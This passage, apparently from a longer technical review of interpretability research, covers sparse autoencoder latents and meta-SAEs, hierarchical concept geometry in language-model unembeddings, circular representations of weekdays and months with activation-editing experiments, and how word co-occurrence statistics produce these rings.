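Splitting does not explain all the additional latents in a larger dictionary. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask added the latents from a 1,536-latent GPT-2 dictionary one at a time to a 768-latent dictionary. The reconstruction error should fall if a latent adds new information and rise if it repeats information the smaller dictionary already has, because the reconstruction then includes that information twice.

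| Highest cosine with a latent in the smaller dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

The first row contains the "novel" latents and the second the "reconstruction" latents. One novel latent responds to "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.35. The paper acknowledges that the 0.7 cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and almost a third of the reconstruction latents still reduced the error. Even so, a sizeable share of the larger dictionary's latents have no obvious parent in the smaller one.

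Other latents have more than one parent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* extends the comparison to more dictionaries and describes latents that are close to more than one latent in the smaller dictionary. The "red circle" latent in Clarke and colleagues' explanation of smaller clusters would be one of these. In a tree, each latent has only one parent, so "red circle" would have to go under either the colour or the shape.

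### Taking "Einstein" apart

If large dictionaries combine concepts in this way, it may be possible to separate those concepts again. The same researchers trained a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder whose inputs are the decoder directions of another. It used 2,304 meta-latents to describe 49,152 latents from GPT-2, with an average of four meta-latents active for each latent. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The last of these is the kind of spelling information that absorption puts into latents for single words.

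The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. In a separate test, a language model was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The wrong options were random latents, however, which made the test easier than if it had required telling a latent for Einstein from one for another physicist.

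Meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest ordinary ones, then retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This supports the idea that large dictionaries contain combinations of what small ones represent separately. But the meta-SAE has its own size and sparsity setting, so meta-latents are not necessarily the model's basic concepts. For example, the latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, but Californian cities seems more like an association than a component. The unexplained 45 per cent may also include whatever is specific to Einstein.

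*MetaSAEs* describes a way to discourage combinations during training. The method trains a dictionary of 20,480 latents for GPT-2 Large alongside a meta-SAE with 1,800. For each decoder direction $d_i$ and its reconstruction $\hat{d}_i$ by the meta-SAE, it computes

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

and adds the average of these values, times a weight, to the main dictionary's loss. The value is close to 1 when the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct the direction, so training pushes directions away from simple combinations of shared parts. One latent for "too", for example, separated into one for "excessively" and one for "also".

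With the best settings, the mean absolute phi was 7.5 per cent lower than in an ordinary dictionary, while the reconstruction error was 9.3 per cent higher. Much of the reduction in phi depends on which ordinary dictionary is the baseline. The one used had a mean of 0.00227, but four others trained independently averaged 0.00215, and compared with those the reduction is only about 2 per cent. The best settings were also chosen partly for their low phi, and the strongest penalty increased phi. On Gemma 2 9B, the changes in phi were small and mixed.

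Lower phi does not necessarily mean less absorption, because a dictionary that represents a hierarchy faithfully needs some strongly correlated latents. In the worked example, the absorbed latents have an absolute phi of 0.11, and separating them would raise it to 0.40.

### Orthogonal hierarchies in the output layer

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies hierarchy in a model without an autoencoder. It examines the unembedding, the final step of a language model, which holds a vector for every token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final activation, so adding a concept vector to the activation changes the score by the dot product of the token's vector and the concept vector.

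They require the vector for "animal" to make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. "Dog" and "eagle" must then have the same dot product with it. In the ideal case, every animal word has the same positive dot product with the vector, and every other word has a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues proved that if such vectors exist, then

$$\ell_{animal} \perp (\ell_{bird} - \ell_{animal}).$$

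If the vector for "animal" is (1, 0) and the vector for "bird" is (1, 1), the difference between them, (0, 1), is perpendicular to "animal", even though the two vectors have a cosine of 0.71. A category such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are the vectors of its members. For natural categories, the polytope is a simplex, which is a tetrahedron when there are four members. Park and colleagues reported this geometry in Gemma for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that links English words by relations such as "a bird is an animal".

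The vector for "bird" in this example has the same form as an absorbed child latent, the parent plus a perpendicular refinement. By Park and colleagues' definition, the merged latent therefore has the right direction for the child concept, and the only fault is that the parent latent doesn't activate with it. We can't tell from a child latent's direction alone whether the sparsity penalty merged two concepts or the dictionary copied a vector the model already had.

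Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that these patterns appear almost everywhere. They applied the same method to emotion words and found "joy" roughly perpendicular to "sadness", although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five made-up categories of unrelated objects showed the same orthogonality and simplices, as did animal categories in an unembedding with random, untrained vectors.

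Part of their explanation is whitening, a step that Park and colleagues apply before measuring angles. It rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which tends to make them perpendicular. Suppose six tokens, a to f, have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Golechha and colleagues call a, b and c "bleggs" and call a a "lant". If the vector for "blegg" is the average of its three tokens, its dot product with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The step from "blegg" to "lant" is therefore perpendicular to "blegg", even though the words mean nothing. (Their own write-up uses the sum of the tokens, for which this relation fails.)

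The same calculation works for any subset of any set of perpendicular vectors of equal length. Gemma has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but two random vectors in that space are nearly so, with a cosine of typically only about 0.02. Simplices are even easier to get, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. Orthogonality and simplices are therefore poor evidence of hierarchy. A better test is whether a vector estimated from some animal words also picks out other animal words, because the members of a nonsense category share nothing that would make this possible.

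### A hierarchy from word counts

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derived a more specific prediction. They observed that words closer together in WordNet tend to co-occur more often, and that their average association falls roughly exponentially with the number of links $d$ between them. For a tree of organisms, they fitted the association as $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. They then treated these values as the dot products of word vectors and calculated the principal directions.

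In a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom, the fitted formula gives a largest eigenvalue of about 3.5, and its direction gives all seven words the same sign. The next eigenvalue, 2.7, separates the plant branch from the animal branch. Two more, both 1.8, separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart proved that, in a regular binary tree, broad divisions of this kind have larger eigenvalues than finer ones whenever the association is positive and falls with distance.

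In tests on many 15-word trees from WordNet, the leading directions matched the theory much better than they did when the words were shuffled. This was true both in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's unembedding, where the results were similar with and without whitening. The comparison answers part of Golechha and colleagues' objection, because shuffled words lack the order from broad to fine.

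Nava and Wyart also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-orthogonality using vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence formula. When they gave concepts the wrong parents, the angles were clearly different. That comparison does not answer the objection, because a wrong parent usually doesn't contain the child's words. With perpendicular token vectors, a child with 20 words and an unrelated parent with 80 would give a cosine of −0.45, whereas any 20 of the parent's words would give 0. A fairer baseline would use made-up but properly nested categories.

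Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that word statistics are enough to produce it. A language model may still rely on the geometry, as with the ring of months.

The unembedding gives little information about how general and specific concepts are divided among latents, since it covers only the model's last step and only concepts that fit in a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also studies earlier layers and multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth". It uses a linear map from a concept's representation in one layer to its parent's in a later layer. The paper distinguishes recovering and steering a parent from a stronger causal test, which checks whether an edit is consistent with the rest of the hierarchy. For example, if an edit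 turned a bird into a fish, the model should still treat it as an animal.

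## Circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, searched dictionaries of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one dimension. They found rings with the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order. They then edited a model's activations, replacing one day's or month's position on its ring with another's, and checked whether the model's answer to a calendar question changed to match.

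### When a feature needs two dimensions

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that maps each input in some set to a point in a space of one or more dimensions. A two-dimensional feature is interesting only if it is more than a combination of two simpler features. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the coordinates can split it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. For example, the latitude and longitude of place names are independent, while French and German never occur together as the language of the current token.

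Some circles are reducible. Suppose a model represents four equally common seasons as the corners of a square, with winter at (1, 1), spring at (−1, 1), summer at (−1, −1) and autumn at (1, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order. The first coordinate separates winter and autumn from spring and summer, the second separates winter and spring from summer and autumn, and knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other.

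The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts, $a$ and $b$, over all rotations $R$ of the feature $f$:

$$S(f) = \min_R I(a;b), \qquad (a,b) = Rf.$$

The seasons' coordinates share 0 bits of information before rotation and 1 bit after a 45-degree rotation, so their index is 0. Seven equally common days on a ring can't have an index of 0, because independent coordinates would put them on a rectangular grid. A circle can't pass through every point of a grid larger than two by two, since a straight line crosses a circle at most twice.

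The mixture index looks for parts that never occur together:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c} P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

In two dimensions, the mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin strip around some line. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the strip extends on each side by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. Suppose half the tokens are French and spread along the horizontal axis, and the other half are German and spread along the vertical axis. A strip around the horizontal axis contains all the French tokens, so the index is at least 0.5. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

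The days of the week are an awkward case for this definition because a token names only one day. Seven exact points on a ring would strictly be a mixture, like the languages, with a mixture index of 2/7 (about 0.29), since a thin strip can hold at most two of the points. A continuous ring would score about 0.22. Whether anything lies between the days therefore affects how far the definition applies.

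Engels and colleagues also revised the superposition hypothesis to say that an activation is a sum of irreducible features, each in its own small subspace, with these subspaces nearly perpendicular. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at least about $e^{Cd\delta^2}$ directions whose cosines are at most $\delta$, where $C$ is a constant. They proved a similar result for subspaces of up to $k$ dimensions, but their construction divides the exponent by $k^2$. They concluded that models probably use extra dimensions only where a concept needs them. This inference assumes that the construction is close to the best possible, but their upper bound on the number of subspaces is far higher.

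### Searching a dictionary for rings

Engels and colleagues expected a circle to be detectable from the dictionary's latents. If only two latents cover the circle's plane, reconstructing nearly every point on the circle requires both, so they fire on mostly the same tokens and have a high Jaccard similarity. If more latents share the plane, each can cover one arc and may rarely fire with the others, but their directions are closer together. For example, seven directions spaced evenly around a plane each have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours.

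The search had four steps:

1. Cluster the decoder directions by cosine similarity. For GPT-2 small, spectral clustering divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. The Mistral 7B dictionaries have 65,536 latents each, which made that method impractical. The researchers instead linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. Layer 8 had about 2,700 of them.
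2. Run the autoencoder on many activations, set all latents outside one cluster to zero, and reconstruct the activations from what remains. Skip tokens on which none of the cluster's latents fires.
3. Apply PCA to these partial reconstructions and plot pairs of components. Each point is a token.
4. Test for irreducibility, either by looking at the plots or by averaging the two indices over several planes.

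In GPT-2 small, this produced rings for the days and months and a curve for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had rings for the days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

Clustering by Jaccard similarity found nothing comparable, although in other cases cosine similarity is the measure that fails to group the latents of one curve. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), such shapes can be recovered from groups of latents after training, but not reliably.

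Some of the published plots show the second and third principal components. The first component mostly reflects how strongly the cluster's latents fire, which also appears in the ring as distance from the centre, so Engels and colleagues suggest viewing the whole shape as a cone. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) scaled the Mistral reconstructions to length 1 and plotted them in three dimensions. The days and months formed loops that bent up and down through the third component, which a flat plot hides. For the GPT-2 years, the order along the curve had a rank correlation of more than 0.99 with the true order.

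Choosing the clearest plane can't explain why the days and months are in order. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring direction, so the chance that at least one of four random planes would show the right order is about 1 in 90. For twelve months, it is about 1 in 5 million.

The choice of clusters matters, since the days and months were the only clear finds among roughly 2,000 Mistral clusters. Engels and colleagues also inspected plots for about 500 GPT-2 clusters. The finds may be few because multidimensional features are rare, because the search method is weak, or because most of these features have more than two dimensions. The separability and mixture indices help only moderately in finding them. Ranking 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the separability index times one minus the mixture index put the days 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the indices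 another way put the months 105th.

### Changing the day inside the model

To test whether models use the rings, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts that depend on calendar order, 49 about days (such as "Two days from Monday is") and 144 about months (such as "Four months from January is"). They put a short introduction before each prompt and took the day or month with the highest score as the model's answer.

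| Model | Weekdays, correct of 49 | Months, correct of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the rings but can't calculate with dates, so a ring is not evidence that a model can. The ring could instead come from word statistics in the text, which can produce one on their own. Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers about months, 17 were one month too early. This suggests a slip along an ordered scale, which could be a circle or a plain count.

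The intervention changed the activation on the token for the starting day or month. Engels and colleagues reduced these activations to their top five principal components and fitted a linear probe, $P$, that maps them to evenly spaced points on a circle. For day number $\alpha$, counting from Monday as 0, the point is

$$c(\alpha) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}, \; \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

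They then replaced the activation with

$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^{+}\big(c(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\big),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all prompts, the rows of $W$ are the five principal directions, $P^+$ is the pseudoinverse of the probe, and $\alpha'$ is the new day. (The published formula leaves out the factor $PW$ before the average, without which the dimensions don't match.) The new activation is thus the average one, except in the plane of the circle, where it has the position for the new day. If the prompt asks for two days from Monday and the edit inserts Friday, the model should answer Sunday.

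They made 294 such edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months in each model, and measured the difference in score between the old correct answer and the new one. They compared editing the circle with copying the top five components from a prompt with the new day, copying that prompt's whole activation at the same layer, and substituting the average activation. In early layers, editing the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation and usually better than copying the five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

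The circle edit's advantage over copying the five components may come from removing other traces of the old day. Copying the components leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including those traces, whereas the circle edit replaces the rest with an average. A fairer comparison would copy the five components and also replace the rest with an average.

In a further experiment, Engels and colleagues fitted the circle within the plane where Mistral's layer 8 dictionary had shown the ring of days. Editing this circle put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 points on average, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary probe. But the dictionary's plane transferred better to other layers. At layer 6, the probe fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect, while the dictionary's plane put the new answer ahead by 2.32. The autoencoder had learned this plane from general text rather than from the calendar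 prompts, so the ring was not just a product of the probe.

These results show that information in the plane of the ring affects the answer, which a plot cannot show. They are weaker evidence that the circular arrangement matters. Each edit inserted one of seven points, and a two-dimensional code with the days in some other order might have worked just as well. Fitting the probe to the days in a shuffled order would test this.

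Engels and colleagues moved the position in layer 5 of Mistral over a grid of angles and distances from the centre. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. However, they recorded only the top answer, which must change abruptly somewhere between two days, so we can't tell from this whether positions between days have their own meaning.

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) reused the month prompts with newer models. Accuracy was 95 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 85 per cent for Mistral 7B v0.3 and 70 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Editing the starting month worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and editing the last token worked in the rest. This confirms where the model uses the starting month. It does not confirm the role of the circle, because the edits added the difference between two months' average activations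 and did not isolate a plane.

### Adding in base ten

The interventions also did not show how the model gets from the starting day to the answer. Small networks trained only on modular addition can add angles with the identity $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, a method known as the clock algorithm. Engels and colleagues suspected that language models do something similar. In layer 25 of Mistral, they subtracted everything a linear regression could predict from the starting day and the interval separately, and the remainder formed a clear circle of answers.

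Llama 3.1 8B appears to use a different method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same circles in this model on the token for the starting day or month. But the model combines the start and the interval at the last token, around layer 18, and a probe couldn't reliably find a circle of answers there until layers 22 to 25. For "six months after August", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

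Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activations between tasks. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from questions about months into addition prompts, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never output a month. It also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, which a circle with twelve positions could not do because both sums correspond to September.

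Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18 account for most of that layer's contribution to both ordinary addition and calendar questions. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Their activity follows circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12.

Both findings can be true. Engels and colleagues' edits changed which starting day the later layers received, and those layers could have turned that day into a number before adding. The circle of answers in Mistral's layer 25 could also appear after the addition. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so Mistral may still work differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, though, the circle of months holds an input to the addition and later its result, and the addition takes place elsewhere.

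### Whether a circle is linear

Engels and colleagues presented the rings as a challenge to the linear representation hypothesis, which they took to mean that every feature is one-dimensional. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that his team's earlier definition had combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are linear, meaning that the model combines features by adding them and represents a stronger feature by a longer vector. Olah considers the second claim much more important. Researchers could adapt most of their methods to features with several dimensions, but they would have to rethink how to interpret a model's weights if features weren't linear.

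A ring can meet this second requirement. Along a ray from the centre through any point on the ring, the day stays the same and only its strength changes. Doubling both coordinates of Tuesday's position leaves its angle unchanged, while doubling only one would turn it towards another day. This is consistent with the evidence that the first principal component tracks intensity and that Mistral's answers depend mainly on the angle.

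The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has the title *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Later work has largely adopted the broader definition. Modell and colleagues call it the multidimensional linear representation hypothesis and write the activation for input $x$ as

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_f \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x),$$

where $\rho_f(x)$ is the strength of feature $f$ and $v_f(x)$ is a vector of length 1 in that feature's subspace. The older hypothesis is the special case in which $v_f$ never changes. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) starts from the same assumption.

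This settles most of the argument over the word, but it doesn't settle whether the ring is one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features that happen to lie in a plane. Prieto and colleagues had used the months to argue for separate features. Olah thought any multidimensional feature could probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, but that continuity would be a reason to prefer the multidimensional description. For example, it would be some evidence for a continuous feature if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

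### What lies between the days

Engels and colleagues tried a test of this kind on layer 30 of Mistral 7B. They projected the activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" onto the plane of the day names. The "very early" phrases shifted towards the previous day and the "very late" phrases towards the next, as one would expect if the ring represented time continuously.

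Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found further support in Llama 3.1 8B. They grouped calendar questions by their answer, averaged each group's activations at layer 28, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages. They then set the activation to successive points along this curve. Between Monday and Thursday, the model's probability shifted smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they followed a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Across weekday paths, the average distance between the steered outputs and the model's natural outputs was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line.

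Part of this result follows from how the curve was constructed. It passes through the average activation for each day along the way, so inserting that average should produce that day. The smooth changes between those points are better evidence of continuity, but layer 28 is close to the output, where blending two activations may lead almost directly to a blend of two answers.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, made edits at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect at layer 28. Moving along the curve changed layer 28 little near each day and a great deal between days, so the effect came in seven steps. The stable regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The pattern also appeared in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model has separate output tokens for the seven days, which could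 themselves produce the steps. When Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday words from the output, the pattern weakened but did not disappear.

Their test of time of day is more direct, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. The hour did shift days towards their neighbours, but never by more than 6.3 degrees, while the days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of about the same size. Almost all the information about the hour lay outside the plane of the ring.

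To test whether the model used these small shifts, Gupta and colleagues took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's activation halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An edit of the same size outside the ring, along the difference between late and early, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The original shifts in Mistral are therefore weak evidence that the ring represents time within a day.

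When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations also stayed near one of the days instead of filling the gap between them. They moved towards the centre of the circle as the odds became more even. At an even split, their distance from the centre was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than when the sentence was certain. A point halfway along the arc between Monday and Tuesday would therefore be a poor guide to how the model represents doubt between them.

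In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered around the plane. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts ending in a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six. They found that the preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days together. Subtracting this shift reduced the typical scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven separate clusters.

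For the days of the week, the evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle, which is close to the strict definition of a mixture. Words such as "weekend" may be an exception, because these tests used the names of days. The position of "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday could be a meaningful intermediate value or just an average of the two days it refers to. Concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may also behave differently, and Gupta and colleagues leave them for future work.

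## How word statistics predict the circle of months

GPT-2, Mistral 7B and the small autoencoder from Prieto and colleagues all arrange the months in a ring. Karkada and colleagues (ICML 2026) showed how to calculate this ring from a table of word counts, without running a neural network. Their derivation also covers concepts that don't wrap around, such as years.

### From word counts to word vectors

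The derivation is about word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues took the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair occurred within 16 words of each other, with more weight for closer pairs. If $P_{ij}$ is the resulting probability for words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of the single words, the entry for the pair in their matrix is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

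Each entry is close to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, but it always lies between −2 and 2. If the words co-occur twice as often as they would by chance, the entry is 0.67 and the PMI is 0.69. If they never co-occur, the entry is −2 and the PMI is minus infinity.

Earlier work showed that training word2vec approximately amounts to finding the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every word, and a word's coordinate on component $\mu$ is that number times $\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$, where $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues computed their embeddings directly from the matrix in this way. If the embedding has enough dimensions and no eigenvalue is negative, the dot product of two word vectors equals the matrix entry for that pair. PCA on the months then depends only on the 12-by-12 block of entries for pairs of months.

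### Twelve months

Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. Write $C_s$ for the value at an interval of $s$ months, counted the shorter way round the year. The row for January is then

$$C_0,\ C_1,\ C_2,\ C_3,\ C_4,\ C_5,\ C_6,\ C_5,\ C_4,\ C_3,\ C_2,\ C_1,$$

and every later row is the same list shifted one place to the right, with the last value moving to the front. A matrix of this kind is circulant, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines whatever the values of $C_s$.

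To see this, number the months from 0 to 11 and give month $j$ the value $\cos(30^\circ k j)$, a wave with $k$ cycles per year. Multiplying the matrix by this list gives, for month $i$,

$$\sum_s C_s \cos\big(30^\circ k(i+s)\big) = \cos(30^\circ k i)\sum_s C_s\cos(30^\circ k s) - \sin(30^\circ k i)\sum_s C_s \sin(30^\circ k s),$$

where $s$ runs over all twelve shifts. A shift forwards and the same shift backwards have equal $C_s$ but opposite sines, so the last sum is zero. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant, which is what makes it an eigenvector. The constant is its eigenvalue:

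$$\lambda_k = C_0 + 2\sum_{s=1}^{5} C_s \cos(30^\circ k s) + C_6\cos(180^\circ k).$$

The cosine and sine waves with the same $k$ have the same eigenvalue. Together they place month $j$ at an angle of $30^\circ k j$ on a circle, so for $k = 1$ the months go around the circle in calendar order.

The symmetry alone does not put the calendar circle first. If months co-occurred only with themselves and with the month half a year away ($C_0 = C_6 = 1$ and the rest zero), $\lambda_1$ would be 0 and $\lambda_2$ would be 2. January and July would then have identical vectors. The calendar circle comes first if association falls steadily with the interval, and in Wikipedia it falls roughly exponentially. Karkada and colleagues describe the year as a loop of length 2 and use

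$$C(\Delta x) = \sum_n e^{-|\Delta x + 2n|/\sigma}.$$

The sum over whole numbers $n$ is there because "January" in a passage about April may mean the January before or the one after. With $\sigma$ = 1, each term falls by a factor of $e$ over six months. The values from $C_0$ to $C_6$ are 1.31, 1.16, 1.05, 0.96, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.85, which give these eigenvalues:

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Components | Share of variance |
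|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.03 | 1 | removed with the mean |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 2 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 1 | 2% |

The first pair has about 3.5 times the variance of the second. For many evenly spaced points, such as the 365 dates of the year, the ratio is

$$\frac{1+4\pi^2\sigma^2}{1+\pi^2\sigma^2} \approx 3.7.$$

A two-dimensional PCA therefore shows a circle, but it leaves out 39 per cent of the variance. The third component rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle. This explains the bends that Modell and colleagues saw when they plotted Mistral's representations of the months in three dimensions.

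The real matrix departs from these assumptions in two ways. The exponential curve doesn't fit the diagonal entries, which pair each month with itself. Correcting them adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which keeps the order of the components but changes the ratio between them. The full matrix also has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues think this is why they typically mispredict the overall size of the components, although they predict the relative sizes and frequencies correctly.

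They compared the predicted shapes with Wikipedia embeddings and with activations in Gemma-2-2B, largely by looking at plots. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-invariant statistics determine embedding geometry*, measured the match for word embeddings, using a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. A function of only the interval between two months predicted the entries for pairs of months with an $R^2$ of 0.87. After they rotated each predicted plane to fit the data, the predicted and actual positions on the first four components had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months.

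"May" is out of place in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the plane. In Gemma-2-2B, "May" on its own was out of place in every layer, but when the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded over successive layers. An embedding with a single vector per word can't adjust to context like this, so here the model adds something to the geometry derived from co-occurrence counts.

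### Years and other open sequences

Years, unlike months, don't wrap around. Karkada and colleagues studied the years 1700 to 2020, and 1700 has neighbours on only one side in that set, so the matrix is no longer circulant. With an exponential kernel, the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, with the cosines shifted to have a mean of zero, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. If the years are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the frequencies $k$ of the sine components satisfy $\tan k = -\sigma k$. With $\sigma$ = 1, the first component is $\sin(2.03x)$ and accounts for 45 per cent of the variance. The second is $\cos(3.29x)$ plus a small constant, with 20 per cent, and the third is $\sin(4.91x)$, with 9 per cent.

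The first component rises along most of the timeline, while the second rises and then falls, so plotting one against the other gives an arch with the earliest and latest years at its ends. The later components oscillate more rapidly along the timeline. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous figure, the curve a point traces when its horizontal and vertical positions oscillate at different frequencies.

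The Wikipedia embeddings follow these curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Those years appear in so many articles that they co-occur with other years in an unusual way, which breaks the symmetry. Gemma-2-2B's activations are distorted for a different reason. The model tokenizes numbers digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations.

Sinusoids also explain why a linear probe can recover a year, because adding enough waves of increasing frequency approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error of the best probe shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of components. The same argument applies to maps. They calculated components for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on distance, and found that word embeddings and Gemma-2-2B vary across the country in a similarly slow way. In Gemma, they first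 had to discard a component that mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. A probe that recovers dates or coordinates is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about time or space beyond which names occur together.

### Without the pairs of months

The ring does not come only from how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every matrix entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months co-occurred exactly as often as chance would predict. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix rather than the text. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months (again without "May") still formed a ring in the right order.

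Deleting the sentences would have been a harsher test, because it would also have removed some of the months' co-occurrences with other words. Pairs that never co-occurred would also have had entries of −2 instead of zero.

The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year, $t$, as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects how often each word appears:

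$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big).$$

Here $t_i$ is the word's peak season and $g$ describes how its frequency varies around that peak. If words depend on each other only through the season, their co-occurrence depends only on the interval between their peaks. For example, if every word's frequency follows a cosine wave that rises and falls 80 per cent from its average, two words with the same peak co-occur 32 per cent more often than chance, and two with peaks half a year apart co-occur 32 per cent less often.

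With 1,000 seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the two eigenvectors for the annual cycle have eigenvalues of about 160. Setting the 144 entries between months to zero can change an eigenvalue by at most about 2, so the annual cycle barely changes. The months keep their places on it because of their co-occurrence with the other seasonal words.

In a smaller experiment, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the twelve months in order without any month–month counts, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The ring of months is thus part of a much larger seasonal pattern in the vocabulary, so deleting a few telling sentences from a training set would probably not remove it.

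### Chords and stars

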